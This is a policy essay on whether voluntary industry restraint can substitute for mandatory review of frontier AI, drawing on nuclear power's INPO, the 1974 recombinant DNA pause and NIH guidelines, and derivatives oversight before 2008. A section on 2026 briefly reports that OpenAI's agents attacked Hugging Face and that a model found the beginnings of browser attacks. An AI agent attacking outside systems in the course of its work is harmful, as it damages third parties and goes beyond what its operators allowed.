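The most successful case of self-regulation is in nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, it inspected 104 reactors every 24 months. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, and SEJ's *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* notes that the country has had no nuclear accident since. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main history of the institute, treats it as a surprising success of self-regulation.

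The utilities had an unusually strong reason to watch one another, because another serious accident at any plant might have ended public tolerance for all of them. They also had a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and nobody can run a reactor without its licence. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO could be gentle with most of its members because they knew the NRC could be harsher.

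The NRC also made it easier for INPO to be frank. An agreement between the two coordinates their inspections, provides for sharing data on plant operations, and sets out a procedure for withholding INPO's reports from the public. Plant managers may admit more to fellow engineers if their admissions won't be published. That secrecy would be harder to defend if INPO were the only inspector.

Devanney, a commentator with a low opinion of the NRC's inspectors, credits INPO's success to the Price-Anderson Act rather than to the regulator. The Act made the owners of nuclear plants in effect insure each other against accidents, so each owner stood to lose money through another's carelessness. INPO was voluntary in theory, but a plant outside it would have found it almost impossible to get insurance. This is a good argument against giving the NRC all the credit, but it doesn't support the case for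 purely voluntary restraint, because the Price-Anderson Act is also a law.

Nobody has seen how INPO would perform without the NRC or the shared liability, so the evidence can't show how much each contributed. The people who wanted to copy INPO thought the regulator mattered. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for oil drilling, which Claims Journal (2010) reported would have supplemented strong federal regulation. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission thought that in both the oil and nuclear industries, the worst company can ruin everyone's reputation, firms have expertise that a government cannot match, and nobody can operate without the government's permission.

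Frontier AI has the first two features but not the third. It also lacks the nuclear industry's protection from competition. King and Lenox noted that government regulation kept utilities from competing hard, so a company that spent more on safety did not risk losing customers to a neighbouring utility. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, nevertheless argues that similar schemes have a useful role in AI, and makes recommendations to national regulators as well as to the industry's own bodies.

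In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) reported in April that several nuclear startups were reluctant to join even INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body. These startups will still need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whereas an AI startup that ignored its industry's voluntary rules would face no regulator before launch.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

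The clearest example in 2026 of government pressure on an AI company's release is OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, which the company called voluntary. OpenAI announced the model on 26 June but at first offered it only to a small group of customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had asked for this because it was worried about the model's skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI gave officials the names of the customers it had in mind, and the officials gave feedback.

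OpenAI said it went along with the government's request because that was the best way to make the model broadly available within weeks, but that it did not want this kind of government access process to become the "long-term default". The company's own rules do not seem to have been the reason, since it said the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce one that worked.

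The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, cited a report that the White House had cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. But the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

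OpenAI's delay was voluntary in the strict sense that no law required it. But two weeks before the announcement, the government had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable, and any company that received a request from the same officials would have had that in mind. Axios concluded in July that AI companies "need to keep the government happy". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was creating "a backdoor licensing regime" out of its existing powers. The staggered release is therefore evidence that OpenAI will cooperate with a government that can hurt it, but it is little evidence of what the company would do if nobody asked.

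### How much of the 2026 restraint was voluntary

The restriction on Mythos Preview is much harder to explain as a response to the threat of law. Anthropic announced it in April, when the administration still opposed regulating the leading AI companies, and the model's abilities then helped to change officials' minds. Anthropic has also asked for binding rules, so it would be odd for the company to withhold a product to prevent them. It may have feared lawsuits or public anger if criminals used the model, but those pressures are different from the threat of new regulation.

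Anthropic's pause in training during the summer is also hard to explain with the pre-emption model. Restraint can discourage campaigners and legislators only if they know about it, and Anthropic kept this pause from the public for several weeks. It may have expected the news to come out, and one of the incidents behind the pause happened during a test by a British government body, so officials knew at least part of what had happened. Even so, a company that wanted to impress Congress would probably have announced the pause at once.

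Either safety concerns or government pressure could have caused OpenAI's decisions in August and September. The company had just learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which was reason enough to stop and add safeguards. It was also dealing with an administration that had recently shown it was willing to take drastic action, and it told that administration about the Astra slowdown without being asked. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord at the White House the next day. The model's faults would be enough to explain that decision, though the timing was convenient.

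The threat of law receded in January 2025, when President Trump, on his first day in office, cancelled a Biden administration rule that had required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Three months later OpenAI changed its policy to allow itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor did, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. One would expect these changes if the companies' commitments depended on the threat of law. But competition was growing too, and Anthropic gave that as its reason. Anthropic also made the Mythos decision less than two months after dropping its promise, with no new federal rule in sight.

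The restraint of 2026 probably had different causes at different companies and for different decisions. The evidence doesn't support the cynical view that all of it was an attempt to avoid regulation. But the threat of law is still a problem for the argument that voluntary restraint makes mandatory review redundant. If even one important developer would take fewer precautions without that threat, a government can't safely assume that the restraint would continue after it promised not to legislate.

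### A threat without a mandate

A critic of mandatory review can accept all of this and reply that a credible threat of legislation may be enough. Congress could make clear that it will legislate if companies become careless, and it might never have to. Companies would keep control of technical decisions that they understand better than officials do, and there would be no statute to become obsolete. Maxwell and colleagues' model gives this argument some theoretical support, since it shows how the threat of a law can have much of the effect of passing it.

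This is a better argument than the redundancy inference, but it leads to a different conclusion, that the possibility of mandatory review is useful and perhaps essential. Someone who accepts it should object when a president praises "self-policing" as though the matter were closed, because companies have less to fear from a government that has already said it is satisfied.

The size of the threat matters too. Suppose a strict law would cost a company $1 billion, and releasing a dangerous model would raise the chance of such a law from 10% to 30%. Avoiding that extra risk is worth $200 million to the company. It would accept a delay that cost $100 million but not one that cost $300 million. The law would also hurt its competitors, but the company has no reason to count their losses. The threat of a law may therefore be strong enough to delay a release by a few weeks but not by a year.

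Voluntary restraint can also weaken the threat of law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the American Political Science Review, reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. All three groups became less interested in stricter government rules when they learned that companies had adopted fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A joint accord signed at the White House by the heads of well-known AI companies is close to the ideal way to produce this effect. Voters, activists and officials may lose interest in regulating AI long before the danger has passed.

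For the threat to work, officials also have to notice when a company stops being careful. Axios cited an Institute for Progress estimate that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do the work the administration had given it, compared with a budget of $15 million. Unless companies had to disclose what their models can do, officials would depend on them to report their own lapses. A credible threat would therefore probably require at least the mildest form of mandatory review.

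A new law may also come too late. Congress can still respond after a chemical industry has polluted too much for a few years, because most of the harm builds up slowly. If a company published the weights of a dangerous model, a law passed the following year could punish the company but not recall the model. The executive branch can act within days, as it did against Fable, but critics of the GPT-5.6 episode objected to this kind of power. According to Roytburg and Nolan, the critics warned that an informal system with no published criteria and no appeal lets officials choose which companies reach the market.

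Congress could reduce both problems by giving an agency the power to review or block a model but telling it to use that power only when a company fell short of published standards. The agency could then carry out the threat quickly, and companies would know how to avoid it. Nuclear power comes closest to this arrangement, although the NRC does not wait for INPO to fail before it inspects a plant. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that regular inspections matter more than the explicit threat, and requiring an AI company by law to admit inspectors would already be mandatory review.

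## Gene-splicing research: the voluntary pause of 1974 and what followed

The biologists who paused some of their own research in 1974 did so before anyone had been hurt and before any legislature had proposed a rule. Nuclear utilities and chemical companies, by contrast, stepped up their self-policing after disasters, and both already answered to regulators. The biologists' pause is probably the best historical case for voluntary restraint, because nearly everyone seems to have kept to it.

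The research used recombinant DNA, which scientists make by using enzymes to cut DNA from different organisms and then joining the pieces. They put the new molecule into a bacterium, usually *E. coli*, which copies it as it multiplies. But *E. coli* lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. The inventors of the technique feared that a bacterium carrying a toxin gene, new resistance to antibiotics or part of a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and spread.

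### Berg's letter and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A microbiologist at another laboratory telephoned him to object to putting such genes into a bacterium that lives in people (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg shelved that part of the work. But other scientists later began requesting materials for the same kind of experiment, and Berg told a reporter he was "really shocked", according to Time's *Doomsday*. His own caution could not protect anyone if other laboratories went ahead, so he and a few colleagues decided to ask everybody to stop.

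*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), a letter published in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to write safety guidelines, and did not propose voluntary restraint as a permanent arrangement.

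Berg and Singer wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists "universally observed" the pause. Both had helped to organise it, but Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written for a federal bioethics commission, also found no known violations. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a secret violation is possible. However, biologists had little to gain from an experiment that was too embarrassing to publish, and at least one, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, gave up work already under way and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop.

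In February 1975 about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the pause without the detailed restrictions that one working group wanted. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. On the last morning the scientists agreed by a large majority that most work should resume with safeguards, but that some experiments should still wait. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson and another signatory, Stanley Cohen, who objected that he had not seen the wording.

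The general pause had lasted seven months. It covered only some experiments, and the scientists who gave them up could continue with other research.

### The NIH guidelines

Within a day of the meeting, an NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976 and were stricter than the scientists' recommendations, according to NIH (1976). They prohibited some experiments and required precautions for the rest based on their estimated risk. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving. For some experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside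 the laboratory.

The guidelines bound NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, but NIH only expected others to adopt them. Other federal agencies soon agreed to apply them to research they paid for. Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that an agency could enforce the guidelines against anyone who took its money, even though they were not law. They were therefore close to mandatory review for a university biologist, while a company using its own money could choose whether to follow them.

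By then the voluntary arrangements were weakening. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the guidelines, later recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he had not waited for an environmental impact statement because the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". He gave no example of a violation, and he had reason to defend his haste, since an environmental group had sued NIH. But he was well placed to know, and his account suggests that scientists were losing patience after about a year and a half.

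Control over funding gave NIH a powerful way to respond to suspected violations. Charles Thomas of Harvard could not use his grants for recombinant DNA research for five months after paperwork for his experiments was found missing. Investigators eventually cleared him of breaking the safety rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without permission. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department.

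### The insulin breach

The first known violation of the guidelines came in January 1977, when researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) were racing a team at Harvard and at least one other group to clone the gene for rat insulin. They used a new plasmid, pBR322, a ring of DNA that carries a gene into a bacterium. An NIH committee had approved it, but the NIH director had not yet certified it. Axel Ullrich, who did the work, had been in the United States for only six months and apparently didn't know that he needed both approvals.

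Cook-Deegan writes that Ullrich and others learned of the mistake on 4 February, but that the experiments continued until at least 3 March. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He then cloned the gene again with a different plasmid that NIH had certified in April, and the university announced the success in May without mentioning the breach. William Rutter, one of the senior scientists, had told NIH's deputy director about the breach informally, and later testified that he had wanted to convey it without creating "a need to disclose". The public found out in September from an article in *Science*.

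The breach posed no real danger. Tests soon showed that pBR322 was safer than the alternatives, and NIH certified it in July. But the breach gave the team an advantage. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were questioning how UCSF had finished so quickly when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer on similar experiments.

Years later, a judge in a patent case reached harsher conclusions than the original investigations. He found that the UCSF researchers had knowingly kept using the plasmid, that the data in their published paper came from the forbidden experiments, and that "commercial interests" had driven the continued work. Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory with Rutter, approached the drug company Eli Lilly on 9 March and the new biotechnology company Genentech three days later. In his notes of a call to Genentech, he wrote: "Lay low. Not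 approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The university appealed against the ruling. Walter Gilbert, the expert who persuaded the judge about the data, had led the rival team at Harvard, but Goodman's notes are damaging even without Gilbert's testimony.

This episode complicates the case both for and against mandatory review. The scientists seem to have kept their voluntary promise in 1974 and then broken a binding condition of their funding in 1977, though the financial stakes had risen in between. NIH's office for this research, which called itself "desperately understaffed", relied on laboratories to report themselves, and the duty to follow rules was not enough without outside checks.

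### Companies and the Cambridge ordinance

The US Commerce Department explained in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* that the guidelines had "no legal effect" on private research. In the summer of 1977, every company that a chemical trade magazine contacted said it was following them anyway (clipping with *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*, Fornell, 1977). Cook-Deegan agrees that privately funded researchers generally complied. But the magazine relied on the companies' own statements, made while Congress was considering whether to require compliance.

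NIH formalised this arrangement in January 1980 by adding a voluntary compliance procedure to its guidelines, under which companies could submit projects for review, although they worried about revealing trade secrets. Officials had also tried to make the rules binding. When Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, released the revised guidelines in December 1978, he told the Food and Drug Administration and other regulators to use their existing powers to extend them to companies. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* states that regulators did compel private laboratories to comply. Fredrickson described the effort more modestly, as helpful in exploring an alternative to a new law. His account seems more likely, since NIH would hardly have needed a voluntary scheme a year later if companies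 already had to comply.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chose mandatory rules over voluntary restraint. Its council held angry hearings in 1976 and temporarily halted the riskier experiments. In early 1977 it lifted the ban and passed an ordinance that applied to every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for the work. A local committee would visit laboratories and review the safeguards for proposed experiments. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the ordinance evidently did not drive the industry away.

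### The failed federal bills

In July 1976 Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits asked President Gerald Ford to extend the guidelines to all research, public and private. A committee of federal agencies concluded that this would require a new law. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978, some with heavy penalties. Most people at first expected one to pass, but none did.

Some members of Congress opposed legislation because they trusted scientists to regulate their own work, according to the National Library of Medicine. Cook-Deegan considered faith in scientific self-regulation "arguably the most important factor" in weakening the demand for a law. Trump made a similar argument about AI companies in 2026. But NIH already constrained most of these scientists through its control over funding, and Congress had other reasons to lose interest. The risks had begun to look smaller,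 the first cloned genes had shown how useful the research could be, and scientists led by Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, had lobbied hard against the bills.

In the spring of 1977, when a law seemed most likely, Congress was also judging the scientists without knowing about the breach at UCSF. Cook-Deegan thought the news might have led to a much stricter law, or might have reassured people if the university had handled it openly. He still thought a rigid law would have been a serious mistake, because the feared dangers did not appear and the research proved enormously valuable.

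The bills may also have made scientists less willing to raise concerns. In March 1977, after protests, local bans and the first federal bills, a television interviewer asked Berg about his decision to speak out. According to Distillations, Berg replied that it had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it over again. People who expect to be punished for admitting a possible danger may keep quiet about it. Legislating in response to voluntary restraint carries this risk, which is a reason to write a law that doesn't penalise disclosure.

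### Why NIH relaxed the rules

In January 1979 NIH exempted many experiments from the guidelines and reduced the precautions required for others. It also began to make universities and other research institutions responsible again for applying the rules. In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated. People who say that the scientists' restraint "eroded" can point to this history, but it matters whether the rules weakened because the danger turned out to be small or because people wanted to get on with profitable work.

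Good evidence supports the first explanation, which Berg and Singer gave. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts reviewed old and new findings about the laboratory strain of *E. coli* and dismissed the fear that it could become an epidemic germ. Other research showed that species exchange DNA in nature. Fredrickson admitted that the original drafters had lacked advice from experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely an epidemic was. By 1995 scientists had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health.

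Susan Wright, a historian of science, put more weight on commercial and political pressure in *Molecular Politics* (1994). Goodman's notes show how quickly commercial interests could affect a university laboratory. Drug companies met with NIH to discuss their problems with the proposed revisions. The scientists who lobbied against legislation had a strong interest in concluding that their work was safe. Watson wanted to end the pause well before the Falmouth workshop.

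The timing favours Berg and Singer's explanation for the rules themselves. NIH made the rules stricter in 1976 and did not relax them substantially for another two and a half years, although scientists were complaining and the race for insulin was at its height. Before relaxing them, it published the proposed changes, held public hearings and met with environmentalists as well as companies. Pressure may still have made officials and scientists more willing to accept reassuring evidence. The later safety record suggests that the evidence was right, but it does not show whether the people who relied on it in 1978 were impartial.

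According to Fredrickson, scientists' willingness to wait was already fading in 1976, before most of the reassuring evidence arrived. Nobody knows what would have happened if the evidence had shown that the experiments were dangerous and had to stop for years. Cook-Deegan suspected that scientists would have broken the rules more often if the rules had been more burdensome or less flexible.

### University biologists and AI companies

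The biologists showed that competitors can agree to stop promising work because of an uncertain danger, and that nearly all of them will comply for a while. An AI company that says competition makes any pause impossible therefore has to explain why. But the pause was never a substitute for review. The scientists asked for guidelines in the same letter that called for the pause, and within two years NIH had replaced their promises with conditions on its grants.

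Those conditions worked largely because basic research depended on public money. AI companies get most of their money from customers and investors, so no agency can stop a training run by withholding a grant. Research on in vitro fertilisation shows how private funding can weaken a government's control. From 1980 the federal government could not fund such research, because the board that had to approve it no longer existed. The work continued in private clinics, and in 1988 a congressional agency concluded that the government had given up its most direct way to influence the research.

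The biologists also formed a profession so small that most of its leading members could fit into a conference centre chapel. They reviewed one another's grant applications and won credit by publishing. There are fewer frontier AI developers than there were laboratories splicing genes, which should make an agreement easier to reach. But an AI company can profit from a discovery without publishing it, so its rivals would find it harder to tell whether it was keeping to a pause. The UCSF researchers became more secretive once they had something to sell. When people at Eli Lilly asked Goodman which plasmid he had used, his notes record the answer as "Can't say".

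## Derivatives and investment banks: voluntary oversight from 1995 to 2008

American financial regulators relied on voluntary arrangements for thirteen years, whereas the biologists' voluntary pause gave way to binding conditions within two. In 1995 six large securities firms offered to report on their derivatives trading, and officials later cited that offer when they argued against new rules. From 2004, five investment banks volunteered for supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). By the end of September 2008, one of the five had gone bankrupt, two had accepted takeovers by commercial banks, and the other two had become bank holding companies, which the Federal Reserve must supervise.

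A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share, a currency or an interest rate. Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million at a variable rate and worries that rates will rise. In an interest rate swap, it agrees to pay a bank a fixed 5% a year on $100 million, and the bank agrees to pay it the variable rate on the same sum. If the variable rate rises to 7%, the bank owes the company $2 million that year. If it falls to 4%, the company owes the bank $1 million. The $100 million, known as the notional amount, never changes hands, so it greatly overstates what is at stake. *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, put the market value of such contracts at about 3% of the notional amount.

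Some derivatives have standard terms and trade on exchanges. Over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives are private contracts between two parties, each of which relies on the other to pay. Outsiders can't easily see who owes what to whom, or how many firms would suffer if one failed. By the end of 1998, the notional amount of OTC derivatives had reached $80 trillion, compared with $13.5 trillion for exchange-traded derivatives, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999).

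### The Derivatives Policy Group

Orange County in California went bankrupt in December 1994 after losses on complex securities. Two months later, a trader's bets on Japanese shares destroyed Barings, a British bank. GAO, the audit office of Congress, had recommended in 1994 that Congress require federal regulation of every major OTC derivatives dealer. Securities firms did much of this business through affiliates that neither the SEC nor the CFTC could regulate.

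In March 1995 six firms, calling themselves the Derivatives Policy Group, published a *Framework for Voluntary Oversight*. They were Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Salomon Brothers, Lehman Brothers and CS First Boston. The Los Angeles Times' *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995) reported that the firms hoped to head off a crackdown by Congress. Each firm would report its 20 largest exposures to the SEC and the CFTC every quarter, identifying customers by code number. If the same code kept appearing, regulators could ask for the customer's name. The firms would estimate their possible losses with their own computer models, and an independent auditor would report on whether they followed the agreed controls.

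Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, welcomed the scheme. He had not asked Congress for a law partly because, he said, "I would not know precisely what to ask for". That was a reasonable position in a new and complicated market, and the firms were giving regulators information that no law required. But GAO later recorded that Congress had not acted on its recommendation because the group's voluntary action, "in the absence of any major market catastrophe", had "replaced the urgency", reasoning that is very close to the redundancy inference.

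The scheme had gaps from early on. In 1997, GAO recommended that the regulators find a way to check whether the firms were keeping their promises about how they treated customers. By 1998, the quarterly reports to the CFTC covered only five of the six firms, omitting Credit Suisse First Boston (formerly CS First Boston).

### Born's inquiry

Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, thought the market had changed enough to justify another review. In May 1998 the commission published 75 questions about whether dealers should have to register, hold minimum capital, keep records or disclose risks. It said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and that any new restrictions would apply only to future contracts. It also asked where self-regulation might make government rules unnecessary. One of the four commissioners dissented because she thought some of the questions did not suit an OTC market.

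Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Levitt objected on the day the CFTC announced the inquiry. Their *Joint Statement* (1998) expressed "grave concerns" and questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction. In June, the SEC (1998) told Congress that nobody had made a convincing case that developments since 1994, or since the Derivatives Policy Group's 1995 framework, justified considering a vast new scheme of regulation. It praised an approach that encouraged "sound industry practices".

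The officials' best argument was about legal uncertainty, not self-regulation. American law generally required futures to trade on an exchange. If the CFTC decided that swaps were futures, some existing contracts might be illegal, and a losing party could try to avoid paying. Summers warned in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee* that merely raising the question was already driving business abroad, though his examples were anecdotal.

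Summers also argued that the parties to these contracts were mostly sophisticated institutions that could look after themselves, and that supporters of regulation "must bear the burden of demonstrating that need". But Born's questions were a way to collect that evidence. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC wanted Congress to freeze the CFTC's power to make new rules while a committee of regulators studied the market instead. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born*, Born (1998) objected that the freeze would prevent the commission from acting even in an emergency.

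### Long-Term Capital Management

Within two months, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was in crisis. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds, and LTCM's partners included two Nobel laureates and a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. At the end of 1997 its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own capital, was about 28 to 1, so a fall of less than 4% in the value of its assets would have wiped it out. After Russia defaulted on some of its debts in August 1998, markets around the world moved against LTCM, and by September it had lost almost 90% of its capital. The Federal Reserve feared that a rushed sale of LTCM's positions might cause some markets to stop working, so it brought the fund's main creditors together to rescue it.

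In theory, those creditors should have stopped LTCM from becoming so dangerous. Days before federal officials visited the fund to discuss its troubles, Greenspan had told Congress that hedge funds were "strongly regulated by those who lend the money". GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) found that the lenders had failed to enforce their own standards. They had relied on the partners' reputations, relaxed their terms during several good years, and competed for a profitable customer. Most did not know how large LTCM's positions were until it was nearly bankrupt.

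The Derivatives Policy Group's reports did not reveal the danger either, because they listed exposures after subtracting collateral, the assets a lender can seize if a borrower doesn't pay. If LTCM owed a firm $500 million and had posted $500 million of bonds as collateral, the firm's reported exposure would be zero. But if LTCM failed and all its creditors sold similar bonds at once, the price might fall by a fifth, and the firm would lose $100 million. LTCM never appeared on the lists of the 20 largest exposures, although it had derivatives with a notional value of about $1.4 trillion.

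Even careful lenders would have had too little reason to worry about the whole financial system. GAO cited estimates that individual firms might have lost $300 million to $500 million each if LTCM had collapsed. Regulators thought its main creditors could survive such losses. A lender that expects to survive will try to protect its own money but has little reason to spend more to protect the wider system. Chemical companies that prevented accidents at their own plants but not pollution downwind faced similar incentives.

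GAO concluded that "prudent standards do not guarantee prudent practices". Four large securities firms held 41% of their assets in affiliates outside their regulated brokerages in 1998, up from 22% in 1994. GAO therefore suggested that Congress let the SEC and the CFTC inspect these affiliates, set capital standards for them and punish violations. Twelve large banks and securities firms instead proposed better voluntary reports that would include customers' names. GAO thought these would help, but noted that firms could still withhold information and regulators could not check the information they received.

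### The 1999 report and the 2000 Act

Congress froze the CFTC's rulemaking from October 1998, about a month after the rescue, until the following March. In November 1999 the President's Working Group, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, reported "no compelling evidence of problems" with private swaps that would justify regulating them under the futures law. Born had left the CFTC by then, and her successor signed the report.

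The Working Group had reasons besides faith in the industry. The futures law existed mainly to protect small investors and prevent manipulation, and the group thought neither was much of a concern with swaps between large institutions. It considered it "highly unlikely" that anyone could use interest rate swaps to manipulate interest rates. Banks later admitted that their traders had submitted false figures for LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, to profit from such contracts. To limit the danger to the financial system as a whole, the group relied mainly on private firms to discipline one another. It did recommend regulating clearing houses, which stand between the two parties to a trade. It also recommended giving the SEC and CFTC more information about securities firms' affiliates, but Greenspan declined to endorse this.

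Congress followed the group's general approach in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. The Act excluded most OTC financial derivatives from the futures law. Officials had earlier declined to impose rules, and now they had removed most of the CFTC's power to impose them, which made it much harder to respond if private discipline failed again.

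### The SEC's programme for investment banks

The Consolidated Supervised Entities programme began in 2004. Five investment banks joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. They had a practical reason to volunteer, since the European Union required large financial groups operating there to have a supervisor for the whole group and accepted an American one. Joining spared the banks' European operations from EU oversight, as SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* explains. The SEC also let their brokerages use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed.

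In return, the banks agreed to let the SEC examine the whole group, including the parent company and its unregulated affiliates. They also agreed to report regularly, keep enough cash and easily sold assets to get through a period without new unsecured loans, and hold capital equal to at least 10% of their risk-adjusted assets. The risk adjustment could greatly reduce the capital a bank needed. If the rules gave highly rated mortgage securities a weight of 20%, a bank with $100 billion of them would count only $20 billion and need $2 billion of capital, so its simple leverage could be 50 to 1.

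The SEC could ask a bank to raise more capital but could not order it to. InvestmentNews' *Cox* (2008) reports that the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, blamed a 1999 banking law for failing to give any agency authority over the parent companies of investment banks. The SEC could have threatened to withdraw the favourable treatment that came with membership, but doing that to a struggling bank might have frightened its lenders and caused the collapse the agency wanted to prevent.

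Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. Its cash and easily sold assets fell from about $18 billion to about $2 billion in three days as lenders and customers withdrew, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with help from the Federal Reserve. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC faults itself in Bear debacle*, the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, found that staff had known about the bank's high leverage and concentration in mortgage securities and had seen "numerous, potential red flags", but "did not take actions to limit these risk factors". Scholl, in *SEC Dropped The Ball*, adds that Kotz found Bear Stearns had in some cases failed to comply "with the spirit" of the programme. The audit also found that the bank had complied with the capital and liquidity requirements. Varma, in *SEC Audit Report on Bear Stearns*, quotes this finding with some exasperation, because he had hoped for an explanation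 of why the requirements were inadequate.

Cox ended the programme on 26 September 2008, after Lehman's bankruptcy, when there were no independent investment banks left to supervise. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*, Cox (2008) wrote that the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He said this was because the banks could leave whenever they liked, which weakened the programme's authority.

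Cox was responding to an audit that criticised his agency, so he had an interest in blaming the law. The audit suggests that the SEC made poor use of the access it had. A bank that left the programme would also have had to satisfy European regulators in some other way, so leaving was harder than Cox implied. His complaint is stronger on capital, since early warnings are of little use to an agency that can't require a bank to raise money. But a compulsory programme with the same capital rules would have passed Bear Stearns too.

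### Greenspan's testimony and the Dodd-Frank Act

On 23 October 2008 Greenspan, who had retired from the Federal Reserve two years earlier, told a House committee that he had been wrong to presume that banks and other organisations were best able to protect their own shareholders. He said that people who had trusted lenders' self-interest to do this, "myself especially", were "in a state of shocked disbelief". This conceded more than the LTCM crisis of 1998 required, because many lenders had now ruined their own shareholders rather than mainly neglecting a danger to other people.

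In November the President's Working Group also changed its position. Its *Policy Objectives for the OTC Derivatives Market* called for mandatory public reporting of prices and trading volumes for credit default swaps, in which one party pays another if a borrower defaults.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made much of this compulsory. Swap dealers had to register with the CFTC or the SEC, hold capital and collect collateral. Parties had to report their swaps to data repositories, send many standardised ones through clearing houses and trade them on regulated platforms. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies and taken public money during the crisis, and the Act prevented them from opting out of the Federal Reserve's supervision simply by giving up their banks.

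### The dispute over leverage

Many accounts of the crisis blame the SEC's 2004 rule for abolishing a leverage limit of about 12 to 1 and letting investment banks borrow far more than before. Andrew Lo, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputed this in a 2012 review of books about the crisis. He pointed out that the limit had not applied to the large brokerages for decades, because they used a different capital test, and that their parent companies had been just as highly leveraged in the 1990s.

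GAO's figures from the LTCM report support him. The table compares them with ratios calculated from the firms' accounts for 2007.

| Investment bank | Leverage in 1998 | Leverage in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34 to 1 | 26 to 1 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
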